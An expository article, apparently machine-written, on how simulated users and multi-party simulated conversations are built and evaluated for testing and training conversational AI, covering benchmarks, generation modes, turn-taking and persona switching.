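# Multi-Party Simulation and Persona Switching for Training and Testing Conversational AI

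## What is a simulated conversation, and what is it used for?

A simulated conversation is one in which a computer program plays the part of at least one person. The program is now almost always a large language model, and it usually talks to an AI assistant that somebody wants to test or train. Sometimes researchers instead have simulated people talk to each other, to study how opinions spread or how people reach bargains. Simulation is used mainly because recruiting real people is slow and expensive. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, add that experiments with real users are very hard to repeat at scale.

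A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating such predictions. The prompt is the text it is given before it starts writing. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model itself, so the effects last beyond any one prompt. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the model's behaviour is scored with a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

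### The basic loop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for customer-service agents. One of its prompts assigns a language model the role of Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad and "very brief". The prompt contains a goal and a persona, which is a description of a character for the model to act out.

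The conversation then runs by itself. The simulated user (the model playing Mei) writes a request. The agent under test, the assistant whose behaviour the developers want to measure, reads it, consults the shop's policy, looks up the order with software tools and replies. The simulated user sees the reply but none of the tool calls, and writes Mei's next message. This continues until the simulated user produces a stop marker. A program then checks that the shop's database matches the only correct end state, in which the bottle is on its way back and nothing else has changed, and that the agent told Mei both amounts. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

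*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the simulated side of this loop as a probability, P(u_t | C_{t−1}, Ψ). Here u_t is the participant's next utterance, C_{t−1} is the conversation so far, and Ψ is the information the model has about the person it plays. Because the model samples from this distribution, Mei words her request differently on each run, and developers can use the variation to measure reliability. An agent that succeeds in three of four runs scores 0.75 for a single try. It scores only 0.5 for two tries, because both runs succeeded in three of the six possible pairs. Yao and colleagues call this stricter measure pass^k, where k is the number of runs that must all succeed. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one try, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

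The prompt also fixes choices that a real customer would make for herself. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user in τ-bench stops only when the goal in its instructions is satisfied. Mei can't lose interest or decide that the bottle isn't worth the trouble. Her willingness to continue is built into the test, and therefore into any leaderboard based on it. Researchers call a measured difference between simulated and real people in the same setting a realism gap, and a later section discusses how large these gaps are.

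Simulated conversations also have to be scored, and a database check is only one way to do it. Rules are fast and consistent, but they need a task with a checkable answer, and they can miss violations. In τ-bench, an agent can earn full marks for processing a return without asking Mei to confirm it, even though the shop's policy requires confirmation. The rules can also be wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) mentions later audits that found faults in the tasks and rewards of the original τ-bench.

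When a rule can't score a conversation, developers ask people to rate it or use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the transcript and scores it. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had models role-play pairs of characters with private goals (one wants to buy a chair for $80, the other to sell it for $90), then asked both human raters and GPT-4 to score the results on seven dimensions. GPT-4 was a usable substitute for human raters in judging whether characters reached their goals, but its scores for whether they kept their secrets had a correlation of only 0.22 with the human scores. The human raters agreed with each other only moderately, so their inconsistency probably explains part of the disagreement.

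A simulated conversation's score depends a good deal on what the scorer checks. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit that packages the whole loop, simulated customers who wanted to change a billing address, which required the agent to verify the account first. With a 14-billion-parameter model as the agent, an LLM judge found that the agent asked for verification in every conversation, but a program that checked the actual sequence of tool calls passed 56% of them.

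### From agendas to prompts

The idea predates current language models. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) traces it to probabilistic models of user behaviour from 1997, and by the mid-2000s it had become a small research field. Researchers built telephone-style systems for booking flights or finding restaurants and wanted them to learn a dialogue strategy, such as when to ask an open question or when to confirm what the caller said.

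*A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) explains why developers needed simulated callers. The recorded conversations were far too few to cover the situations a system could get into, and the best strategy might not appear in them at all. So developers first trained a statistical model on real dialogues to predict what a caller would say next. Then they let the system practise on that model by reinforcement learning, for as many conversations as they liked. According to the survey, each simulated caller should be consistent within a conversation, for instance in patience and expertise, while the simulated callers as a group should be as varied as the real population.

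*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulator that can be built without recorded conversations. Its simulated user has a goal, such as finding a central bar that serves beer and getting its name, address and phone number, and an agenda, which is a stack of things still to say. If the system mishears and replies, "Ok, a wine bar. What pricerange?", the simulator puts "cheap" on the stack, puts a correction about the beer on top of it, and says the top item first. The price stays on the stack for a later turn, so the agenda acts as a crude memory and keeps the simulated user working toward its goal.

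They trained a system on 60,000 such dialogues, giving it 20 points for success and deducting one for every turn. Then 40 real people tried it. The system found a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations, or 90.6%, even though the speech recogniser got nearly 30% of the words wrong. This is early and fairly convincing evidence that training on simulated users carries over to real ones. However, the task was narrow, and the paper has no comparison with a system trained another way.

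Agenda-based simulators worked with symbols such as "inform(drinks=beer)", so they didn't imitate how people speak. Next came neural networks trained on user data. They needed enough data, and *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) adds that they were harder to interpret. Datasets of people talking in character gave simulators personalities to imitate, which the agendas lacked. Ni and colleagues list PersonaChat (2018), a collection of two-person chats in which each speaker has a short written profile, among the key datasets of this kind. Large language models then removed most of the work, since developers can now create a fluent simulated user for almost any setting by writing a one-paragraph description. Developers can still fine-tune a model on real users' messages when a prompt isn't enough.

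### Testing, training and studying people

Simulated conversations serve three purposes, and a simulator that suits one may be poor for another.

A simulator used for testing should give an assistant about the same score as real users would. Bernard and Balog write this requirement as |M(CA, U) − M(CA, U*)| ≤ ε, where M(CA, U) is the performance of an assistant CA with real users U, M(CA, U*) is its performance with simulated users U*, and ε is the tolerated difference. A simulator can rank two assistants correctly and still fail this requirement. Suppose the assistants succeed with 10% and 20% of real users. If one simulator estimates 5% and 80%, and another estimates 15% and 25%, both rank the assistants correctly, but a developer who relied on the 80% would badly misjudge what was ready for release. For testing, simulated users can sound wooden, provided the assistant fails with them about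 as often as it would with real people.

When simulated users are used to train an assistant, they must behave like real users at each turn. The assistant adapts to their behaviour, so if they never get annoyed, it can't learn from them what annoys people. They must also respond sensibly to things no assistant has yet tried, because the assistant will try new things during reinforcement learning. Bernard and Balog therefore define the training objective as similarity between the simulated user's policy and the real user's, where a policy is the rule each uses to choose what to do next. The reward can also be simulated. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's scores of role-played conversations to improve the models that played the roles.

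A simulator that behaves more like real users may not predict scores better. Bernard and Balog ranked five simple simulators, which differed in patience and attitude, first by how closely they matched real users' behaviour and then by how closely they matched a reference success rate. The two rankings were negatively correlated in six of ten comparisons. I would not rely on that figure alone, because four of the five datasets did not record whether the user succeeded, so success was estimated using a formula with hand-picked weights.

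Better evidence came in November 2026, when *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues) used six simulators to replay 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and games. One simulator behaved most like the users, but a different one best reproduced a reference ranking of the agents. The team had designed both the most user-like simulator and the measures of likeness, but the split between behaving like users and ranking agents correctly matches the earlier result.

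The third purpose is to learn about people themselves. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) mentions polarisation and the spread of information through social networks, where experiments on real people may be impractical or unethical. In such studies the simulated behaviour is the finding, so any error in it becomes an error in the conclusion. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, therefore distinguish exploratory from confirmatory research. In exploratory work, a rough likeness is enough, because researchers use simulated participants only to spot a confusing question or choose which experiment to run, and real people provide the evidence afterwards. For confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis about a human population, they argue that a good match in one experiment can't rule out systematic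 bias in the next. They favour collecting some human data alongside the simulated answers and correcting statistically for the difference.

### What a third participant adds

Most of the work so far involves two speakers. In November 2025, OpenAI brought its assistant into group chats of up to 20 people. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Launches Baffling Group Chats* quotes one of the company's suggested uses, planning a weekend trip with friends. This will be the running example from here on.

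Dana, Luis and Petra are planning a weekend away in a group chat that includes an assistant. Dana can spend 150 euros, Luis 300 and Petra 600. Dana has lost her job, and only Luis knows. He has promised in a private message to pay for her train ticket, and Petra and the assistant don't know about that either.

In a group conversation, unlike one between two people, it isn't always clear whom a remark is addressed to or who should speak next. When Petra writes "could you do Friday evening?", she may be asking Dana, both Dana and Luis, or the assistant that is looking up trains. If she then proposes an expensive hotel, Dana might object, Luis might object on her behalf, or nobody might reply. The assistant has to judge whether to step in, and OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* describes teaching the model when to respond and when to stay quiet. *Beyond Dyadic Dialogue* (2026), a survey of multi-party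 conversation, notes that topics also interleave, so a reply about the hotel may arrive after three messages about trains.

The side agreement and the secret cause a different problem. Luis's promise changes what Dana can afford, but it doesn't appear in the group chat. The assistant could put Dana in an awkward position by asking in front of everyone why her limit is so low, without breaking any rule it could have known about. The secret also complicates the simulation. In script mode, one model call writes everyone's lines, so the information about Dana's job is available when it writes Petra's. Separate-agents mode generates each friend's lines separately, using only what that friend knows. In either mode, Petra may sound less like herself as the chat goes on, which researchers call persona drift.

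*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a published benchmark similar to this example. It has 650 travel-planning tasks for groups of two to six, in which one assistant talks to several simulated travellers with private budgets and tastes. If the assistant addresses a traveller by name, that traveller speaks next; otherwise the travellers take turns in a fixed order. The assistant can ask someone to compromise or split the group for part of the trip. Each traveller's satisfaction is a sum of points, such as 2 for meeting a "must" and minus 1 for violating an "avoid". Group utility is the average satisfaction, less a penalty for splitting up, and fairness is the lowest satisfaction divided by the highest. If a plan gave Dana 2 points, Luis 5 and Petra 8, its utility would be 5 but its fairness only 25%.

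The benchmark also uses an LLM judge to score the quality of the process, and the two kinds of score can differ widely. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, got 85 out of 100 from the judge, but only 1% of its itineraries passed all the feasibility checks. Newer models may well do better. The simulated travellers are not allowed to volunteer preferences, and they speak only when the assistant addresses them or a plan violates something they feel strongly about. Cheng and colleagues chose these rules so that the score would reflect the assistant's skill at eliciting preferences and not the travellers' helpfulness. Everyone also writes in one shared chat, so there can be no private promise like the one Luis made to Dana.

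## How is a conversation among several simulated people generated?

To simulate the group chat between Dana, Luis and Petra, a developer has to decide how many model calls to use, what information to give each one, how to pick the next speaker, and how much of the conversation's structure to fix in advance. These choices are partly independent, so simulators can work very differently.

### Who writes the lines

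For the trip chat, script mode puts all three budgets, Dana's lost job and Luis's promise in a single prompt. In separate-agents mode, each friend has their own prompt, and only Dana's and Luis's mention the lost job and the train ticket. When Petra's turn comes, the program sends the model her prompt and the chat so far, receives one message, and adds it to the shared chat. One model can play all three friends because they differ only in the text sent with each call.

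These modes differ in both how much the writer knows and whether one call writes everybody's lines. An intermediate condition called mindreaders helps separate these two differences. Each character still has its own prompt and writes its own lines, but every prompt also contains the other characters' goals and secrets. Mindreaders is a useful experimental control, but it simulates the trip poorly because Petra's prompt would mention Dana's job.

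Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared the three modes in *Is this the real life?*, using SOTOPIA's two-character role-play scenarios. They ran 450 simulations for each model and mode (90 scenarios with five pairs of characters each). GPT-4 rated how well the characters reached their goals on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Mode | What the model knows | What one call writes | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
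| Script | Everyone's goals and secrets | The whole conversation | 8.44 | 8.40 |
| Mindreaders | Everyone's goals and secrets | One character's next line | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Separate agents | One character's goals and secrets | One character's next line | 6.95 | 7.49 |

For Mixtral, missing information explains most of the difference between script mode and separate agents. Letting each agent see the other character's goals and secrets closed 0.81 points of the 0.91-point gap. For GPT-3.5, it closed only about a third of the gap.

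Two kinds of scenario help explain the scores. In one, strangers at a party, each with a private list of friends, try to find out whether they have a friend in common. In script mode, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for separate agents. One scripted character asks, "Speaking of friends, do you know Jacob?", and Jacob is the shared friend. Similarly, in the trip chat, Petra might suggest a hostel that costs just under 150 euros, despite knowing nothing about Dana's finances. She would seem considerate, but only because the model had Dana's budget in its prompt.

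In the other kind of scenario, a buyer and a seller haggle over a second-hand item. The scripted characters reached a deal in 94% of conversations. The separate agents reached one in 30%, and often failed because one of them walked away. Mindreaders, who knew the other side's target price, still did significantly worse than script mode. A model that writes both sides as one story probably tends to end it with a sale.

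Human raters also found the scripted conversations more natural, partly because the separate agents were long-winded. Developers who choose a generator by reading samples may therefore favor the scripted mode, even though access to information is least realistic in that mode.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to train separate agents to converse as well as the scripts. They generated 1,252 scripted conversations and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write one character's next line without seeing the other's goal. Its score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, and raters no longer significantly preferred the scripts. But the gain came largely from bargaining, where the share of conversations that ended in a deal rose from 30% to 93%. The model had apparently learned to agree rather than to negotiate. It barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had picked up the scripts' habit of suggesting names early, but it couldn't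 see the other character's list, so the names were often wrong. This contrast is somewhat uncertain, because an appendix table in the same paper shows the fine-tuned model doing very well with mutual friends and badly at bargaining. The deal rates and sample conversations fit the main text better.

Both models date from 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, and it's unclear how large the gap would be with current models. In the paper, GPT-4, a stronger model, sounded natural in almost all cases when given examples of casual speech and instructions to be concise, so the long-windedness was probably a weakness of the models of the time. Better models should also be better at finding things out by asking. The leak in script mode is harder to attribute to older models, because it comes from the prompt. As long as the same call includes Dana's secret and generates Petra's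 lines, the developer has to trust the model not to use the secret in those lines.

*SPASM* (2026) makes a more formal case for separate prompts. It treats each turn as depending on the conversation so far and on a configuration λ, which includes the prompt and the sampling settings. One-pass generation uses λ_global for every turn, while generating each role separately uses λ_A for speaker A's turns and λ_B for speaker B's. Setting λ_A = λ_B = λ_global makes the second method reproduce the first, though it also gives every character the others' secrets. The second method can therefore produce every distribution of dialogues that the first can, and possibly others (F_one ⊆ F_multi). This shows that separate prompts give the developer at least as much control, but not that the resulting conversations are better.

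Researchers don't always disclose which mode their published simulations use. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of Generative Agents, a well-known 2023 simulation of a small town, to find out how its characters talked. An early version of the simulation used something close to script mode. Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a "simulation card" that states, among other things, what information the agents share.

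### Who speaks next

In script mode, the model sets the order of speakers as it writes. Separate agents need a rule for who speaks next. Two speakers can alternate, but if three friends take fixed turns, Luis may have to answer a question that Petra asked Dana.

In *Multi-Party Chat*, Wei, Shuster and colleagues (2023) compared four designs using MultiLIGHT, a set of 10,917 conversations they collected for the study. In each conversation, three people played characters in a fantasy world, such as a tavern owner or a talking mouse, and could write whenever they liked. The researchers measured how often three of the designs predicted the next speaker correctly. Random guessing among three people would be right 33.3% of the time.

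- **Silence or utterance.** At every turn, each character's model produces either a message or a special silence marker. The best version predicted the next speaker correctly 36.5% of the time.
- **Speaker and utterance.** One model writes a name followed by a message, such as "Dana: That's too much for me." If the name belongs to a real participant, the program waits for that person to write. This design reached 49.5%.
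- **Speaker only.** One model outputs just the name. The best version reached 54.4%.
- **Utterance only.** The model writes a message for a speaker whom another component has chosen, so it makes no prediction of its own.

The first design does badly because several separate decisions have to be right at once. If Petra asks Dana a question, Dana's model should answer, while Luis's and Petra's should stay silent. If each model is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 0.8³ = 51% of the time. At 70% each, this falls to 34%, about the same as guessing. When a model is wrong, two characters may try to speak at once, or nobody may speak. Wei and colleagues broke such ties by choosing the character whose model gave the silence marker the lowest probability, but the design still did badly.

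The training data made the problem worse. At any turn, two of the three characters are silent, so a model that never speaks makes the right decision for its own character two-thirds of the time. As Wei and colleagues removed more of the examples in which a character stays silent, the models went from almost never speaking to almost always speaking, but their accuracy at predicting the next speaker barely changed.

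A speaker-only model avoids the conflict by making one choice among all the candidates. The most accurate one was the smallest, with 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 2.7 billion for the largest. When Wei and colleagues included the next message in its input, its accuracy at identifying who wrote that message rose from 54.4% to 85%. A message's content is a strong clue to its author, but a system that picks the speaker first must do so before the message is written.

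Although trained turn-taking predicted the next speaker better, crowdworkers who chatted with two simulated characters noticed no clear difference between it and random turn-taking. Improving the messages mattered much more. A model trained on MultiLIGHT raised the average rating from 2.5 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the share of messages in which a character seemed confused about who it was from 25.5% to 2.2%. Wei and colleagues suggest that in open-ended role-play, almost anyone can reasonably speak next. The order of speakers probably matters more in the trip chat, where Dana may never have to mention her budget if Luis objects to Petra's hotel first.

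Another option is to have a manager choose who speaks next. *ConvoGen* (Gody, Goudy and Tawfik, 2025) first has GPT-4o invent a group of related personas, a situation that brings them together, a topic and an opening line. It then creates one agent for each persona. A group chat manager, which is another model call, picks a speaker based on the conversation so far and the agents' names and descriptions. It sends that agent's message to everyone and picks again, until the chat reaches a maximum number of turns.

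In the trip chat, the manager might pick Dana to speak after Petra suggests an expensive hotel, because Dana's description mentions a tight budget. That would keep the conversation on track, but the real Dana might have said nothing. The manager therefore acts a little like the all-knowing writer in script mode, even if each agent sees only its own secrets. Every message goes to the whole group, as in GroupTravelBench, so the developer would have to write Luis's private promise into his and Dana's prompts beforehand.

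ConvoGen's agents at first averaged 54 to 96 words per turn, depending on the set-up, compared with 12 to 14 in three collections of human two-person chats. After Gody and colleagues told the agents to limit the length of their replies, the average fell to between 20 and 23. An LLM judge gave the conversations built on newly invented personas about 4.8 out of 5 for matching their personas and situations. However, the judge had to explain why each conversation matched before scoring it, which may well have raised the scores. Gody and colleagues collected no human ratings and did not test whether the manager picked the people who would have spoken in a real group.

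Other experiments suggest that models have difficulty choosing the next speaker. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, gave models the last five messages of recorded group chats and asked who would speak next. GPT-4o was right 69.7% of the time when the latest message addressed a particular person. When the message was open to anyone, as about 95% of messages in the collection were, its accuracy fell to 12.1%, no better than the 12.7% expected from random guessing. Asking it to reason first raised this to only 18.7%.

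Models can learn to recognise an open turn. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to name the next speaker or answer "anyone", and it classified 85.3% of open turns correctly. Without that training, models may tend to name a particular person even when the turn is open. In *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Mori (2026) found this bias in models that process images as well as text, and reduced it by stating the rules of turn-taking explicitly.

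Models also rely on different cues than people do to decide who speaks next. *MPCEval* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined chats in which groups solved a problem together. In the human conversations, recent messages had mentioned the next speaker by name 22% of the time, compared with an average of 32% for the speakers that models predicted. The human speakers were more likely to be continuing an exchange they had recently taken part in. A simulator that gives participants a turn only when they are named will therefore miss many of the moments when they would have spoken anyway.

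Liu and colleagues argue that the missing information is what the participants are thinking. Whether Dana or Luis responds to the hotel depends on her worry and his promise, neither of which is in the chat. The researchers' system, Inner Thoughts, therefore generates what each participant might say before deciding who speaks.

For Luis, the process starts when a message arrives or the chat has been quiet for ten seconds. The program searches his stored memories for anything related to the latest message, and might find his promise to pay for Dana's ticket. The model then writes a few short private thoughts. Some are quick reactions, and others, such as "I should suggest somewhere cheaper," draw on the memories. The program then prompts the model again to give reasons for and against saying each thought, and to rate from 1 to 5 how motivated Luis is to say it.

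The criteria for this rating come from a study in which 24 people reread their own group chats and explained why they had spoken or stayed quiet. They mentioned relevance most often, but also whether someone had already made the point and whether others had had a chance to talk. Liu and colleagues calculate the final score as

score = 1.02ⁿ × Σ i · p(i),

where p(i) is the probability that the model assigns to rating i, and n is the number of time steps since the participant last spoke. Suppose the model gives "I should suggest somewhere cheaper" a 30% chance of a 3 and a 70% chance of a 4. Its score is 3.7. If Luis has been silent for six steps, the same thought scores about 4.17. With a threshold of 4.09, which Liu and colleagues used for a reserved character, he would hold the thought back at first and say it later. If Petra has addressed somebody else, he needs to pass a separate threshold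 for interrupting.

As in the silence-or-utterance design, each participant decides separately whether to speak. But each decision has a graded score, so the participant with the most to say is more likely to get the turn.

To test Inner Thoughts, Liu and colleagues generated 50 conversations with it and 50 with a baseline, each with four simulated participants and 15 turns. In the baseline, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 predicted the next speaker, and a model then wrote the message from a fixed persona. Ten people each watched five pairs of conversations and preferred the Inner Thoughts version 82% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on all seven measures, most clearly on how appropriate the turn-taking was.

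This is good evidence that the system as a whole produces better-looking conversations, but it doesn't show that better timing was the reason, because the baseline participants also had no private thoughts to draw on when writing. Several evaluators complained that the baseline participants talked past each other. The system also sometimes generates irrelevant or contradictory thoughts, and the team set its thresholds by trial and error. The right threshold may depend on users' taste. When 12 people chatted with three versions of such an agent on Slack, six liked the moderately active one best, four the most talkative and two the most reserved.

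### Imposing a structure

With the methods above, the structure of the conversation mostly emerges turn by turn. A developer can instead train a model on group conversations or specify the structure in the prompt.

Developers usually fine-tune language models on two-party conversations. Wang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Party Supervised Fine-tuning of Language Models for Multi-Party Dialogue Generation*, instead fine-tuned them on dialogues with more participants. Their method, MuPaS, includes two training strategies that let the model simulate the whole group. They report that it predicted the next speaker more accurately and that its messages scored higher in both human and automatic evaluations. It also produced reasonable conversations for scenes, topics and roles unlike those in its training data.

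Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Generalize to Multi-Party dialog?*, fine-tuned models on multilingual podcast conversations and found only marginal improvements. A model with 70 billion parameters gained at most one percentage point over one with 8 billion.

Results for speech are more encouraging. *MultiTalk* (2026) describes a model that can listen and speak at the same time. Training on long conversations among several people raised its score for multi-party skills from 2.41 to 8.56. A model with 30 billion parameters scored only 2.81, so size alone doesn't seem to provide these skills. But a rival model that wasn't trained on the new data scored 9.00, and all the models scored far below people on the benchmark as a whole (13.15 against 68.74). These studies measure different things, so they don't establish how much fine-tuning helps in general. Their results are consistent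 with MultiLIGHT's finding that a larger model isn't reliably better at group conversation.

In *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints*, Penzo, Guerini and colleagues (2025) used unmodified models and specified the structure of the conversation in the prompt. Each conversation had to be a debate on a controversial topic such as universal healthcare, with four to six speakers and 15 messages of at most 50 words each. The prompt set how many speakers were for and against. Every message had to name its addressees, the first had to address everyone, and nobody could address themselves.

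The team tried two ways to generate these debates. In the first, the model wrote the whole conversation in one pass. In the second, it created the speakers and their opinions, then repeatedly chose who would address whom and wrote that message. The model still knows everyone's opinion when it writes each line, so this turn-by-turn method isn't separate-agents mode. The comparison therefore tests the effect of splitting up the writing while the model can still see every opinion.

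Splitting the generation up usually made the models much better at following the instructions. Penzo and colleagues generated 102,600 conversations with each model and method. The share that met every requirement rose from 20.3% to 77.7% for Qwen2.5 and from 15.2% to 66.5% for Llama 3.1, but fell from 4.3% to 0.9% for Ministral. When generating a conversation in one pass, the models had particular trouble with the number of speakers and the split of opinions. These were small models from 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger recent ones may well follow such instructions better.

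The turn-by-turn method also took four to eight times as long, which removes much of its advantage if the developer only needs a given number of valid conversations. To get 10,000 valid conversations from Qwen2.5, a developer would have to generate about 49,000 in one pass or 13,000 turn by turn. Generating in one pass and discarding the failures would take no longer, and possibly half as long. The main reason to generate turn by turn would then be quality. That method produced less repetitive text, especially with Llama 3.1, but two experienced annotators who rated 96 of the valid conversations had no consistent preference. They rated the one-pass versions slightly higher for naturalness (4.46 against 4.29 out of 5 for Llama 3.1, and 4.33 against 4.00 for Qwen2.5).

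Constraints are useful when a developer needs many examples of a particular situation, such as a group in which two friends want the cheap hotel and one wants the expensive one. They are less suitable for measuring how often such disagreements arise, because the developer has already specified the disagreement in the prompt.

Fixing some features of a conversation doesn't make the others realistic either. Penzo and colleagues compared the pattern of replies in their synthetic debates with 13,714 real chats of the same length from a support channel for Ubuntu, an operating system. The simulated speakers addressed more of the other participants, had more back-and-forth exchanges and more often formed groups of three in which everyone talked to everyone else. Penzo and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted training data with richer interactions than social media provides, but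 it could be a flaw for someone trying to reproduce a real group. Technical support is also a poor comparison for a political debate or a discussion of a weekend trip, because people often come with one question and need only one person to answer it.

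## How does one model play several personas and switch between them?

"Persona switching" can mean four things, and the trip chat could contain all of them. One model can write for Dana, Luis and Petra in turn, using a different prompt for each. A character can change as the developer planned, as when Petra starts out irritable and softens if the others are kind to her. The developer can tell the model halfway through the chat to switch from playing Petra to playing somebody else. And the assistant can keep the same persona but change how it explains things, for example by using simpler words when Dana seems confused.

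Characters also change when nobody planned it. These changes are hard to judge because real people change during conversations too. A simulated character who never gives way may be as unrealistic as one who forgets who they are.

### One model, several characters

In separate-agents mode, one model can play all three friends because only the text sent with each call differs. The weak point is how the program labels the messages in that text. Developers train chat models on transcripts in which each message has a label, usually "user" or "assistant", and the models learn to write the assistant's part. When two simulated people talk, the program therefore has to label each character's messages "assistant" in that character's own calls and "user" in the other's. If it sends the same labelled transcript for both, one character's own words will be labelled as the partner's.

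*SPASM* links this to a failure called echoing, in which a character takes over its partner's role. The simulations paired a client who wanted advice with a responder who gave it. Two human annotators looked for any message that fitted the partner's role better than the speaker's own. In simulations that used an ordinary labelled transcript, they found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on which models played the two parts. When GPT-4o-mini played the client, the rate was at least 57%.

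A simple remedy for echoing is to store each message with its speaker's name and, before each call, relabel the transcript from the next speaker's point of view, as SELF or PARTNER. The wording and order of the messages stay the same. With this change, the annotators found no echoing in any of the nine model pairings. An LLM judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations, but the annotators didn't confirm any of these cases.

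Relabelling did less about gradual drift. To measure it, the simulation asks a character the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation before and during the conversation, then compares the answers:

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ)).

A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The cosine measures how similar the two lists are, so identical answers give a drift of 0. Relabelling lowered drift significantly in eight of nine comparisons, but by 0.042 at most. These conversations had two speakers and no more than 20 messages. In a group, Luis's copy of the transcript would need a separate label for each friend, such as PARTNER(Dana). The paper suggests this extension but doesn't test it.

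### Changing a character on purpose

The easiest way to switch a model from one persona to another is to add a new persona prompt to the end of the conversation. Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, write this as C₂ = C₁ ⊕ P₂, where C₁ contains the old persona prompt and the conversation so far, P₂ is the new persona prompt, and ⊕ means "append". The model therefore still reads the old prompt after the switch.

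Researchers tested persona switching on a 7-billion-parameter model that processes both images and text. They gave it a high or low level of one personality trait, had one round of dialogue with it, and then told it to adopt the opposite level. Afterwards the model filled in a standard personality questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. It scored 4.0 for openness with no persona and 1.0 when its only persona was low in openness. When it had to switch from high to low openness, it scored 2.3. The new prompt lowered the score, but only a little over halfway from the no-persona score to the minimum.

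Jia and colleagues conclude that the old persona still influences the new one. This is plausible, but they compare the switched model with one that had no earlier conversation, and a neutral exchange might also have weakened the new prompt's effect. Another of their results doesn't fit a simple dilution of the new persona. On a benchmark that tests whether models misread images, the model answered 14.1% of questions correctly as an extravert and 23.9% as an introvert. After switching from introvert to extravert, it answered 29.9% correctly, more than with either persona alone.

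An appended prompt suits a single abrupt change, but a mood that should rise and fall with the conversation needs a rule for when to change it. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for a virtual patient in medical training. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and has rules for moving between them. The patient has five levels of dominance and five of warmth, which gives 25 combinations. Each level has a short description, and the program puts the descriptions of the two current levels into the patient's prompt.

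After each message from the user, another model call scores it for dominance and warmth. The program updates its estimate of the user's mood and then draws the patient's next level at random. The probabilities are a weighted sum of four parts:

δ = w_d · N(s_d) + w_c · N(s_c) + w_q · P_q + w_o · P_o.

N(s_d) and N(s_c) are narrow bell curves centred on the patient's default and current levels. P_q carries over probabilities from earlier turns, which makes the patient's level change more slowly, and P_o reflects the user's behaviour. The default level has a weight of 0.1, the current level 0.5 and the user's behaviour 0.1, which leaves 0.3 for the earlier probabilities.

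Suppose, as a simplified case, that the patient starts at the coldest level, which is also the default, and the program places the user at the warmest level after every message. As long as the patient stays cold, the chance of a jump to the warmest level is 10% after the first message, 16% after the second, and approaches 25% as the conversation continues. A patient who has warmed up can also fall back, because the default level still has an influence however kind the user is. In a long conversation, the chance of falling back also approaches 25% per message.

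Forty people talked to a simulated patient who wanted an appointment and was at first dominant and uncooperative. On average, the patient became warmer with friendly users and also became less dominant. In conversations of more than 15 turns, the patient sometimes became domineering again when users grew frustrated. Pielage and colleagues attribute this to the random transitions, whereas a real patient might lose their temper again for a reason.

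The study shows that the mechanism runs but provides less evidence about whether the patient is realistic. The patient warmed to friendly users because the rules prescribe it. The scoring of messages was also weak. Pielage and colleagues compared several models' scores for 109 German messages with those of three raters with a background in psychology. GPT-4.1 mini did the scoring in the user study. With the better of two prompts, it came within one point of the human rating for 73% of messages on warmth but only 33% on dominance, so the changes in dominance deserve little trust.

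A third mechanism changes the model's weights for a few sentences at a time. Schuchert and Holz (2026), in *Aura*, used it to make an assistant adapt its explanations to the listener. They trained five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a program can add to a finished model or remove again. For an input x, a layer of the adapted model computes

h = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx,

where W₀ contains the original weights, B and A are two small trained matrices, r sets their size and α sets how strongly they count. One adapter adds analogies and another adds examples. The other three summarise, simplify, or acknowledge the user's frustration.

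A webcam records the user's face while the assistant's answer appears on the screen. The program estimates whether the user is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. When the evidence persists, it swaps adapters at the end of a sentence. The swap takes less than 10 milliseconds, and the conversation stays in the model's working memory, so the new adapter continues the same answer.

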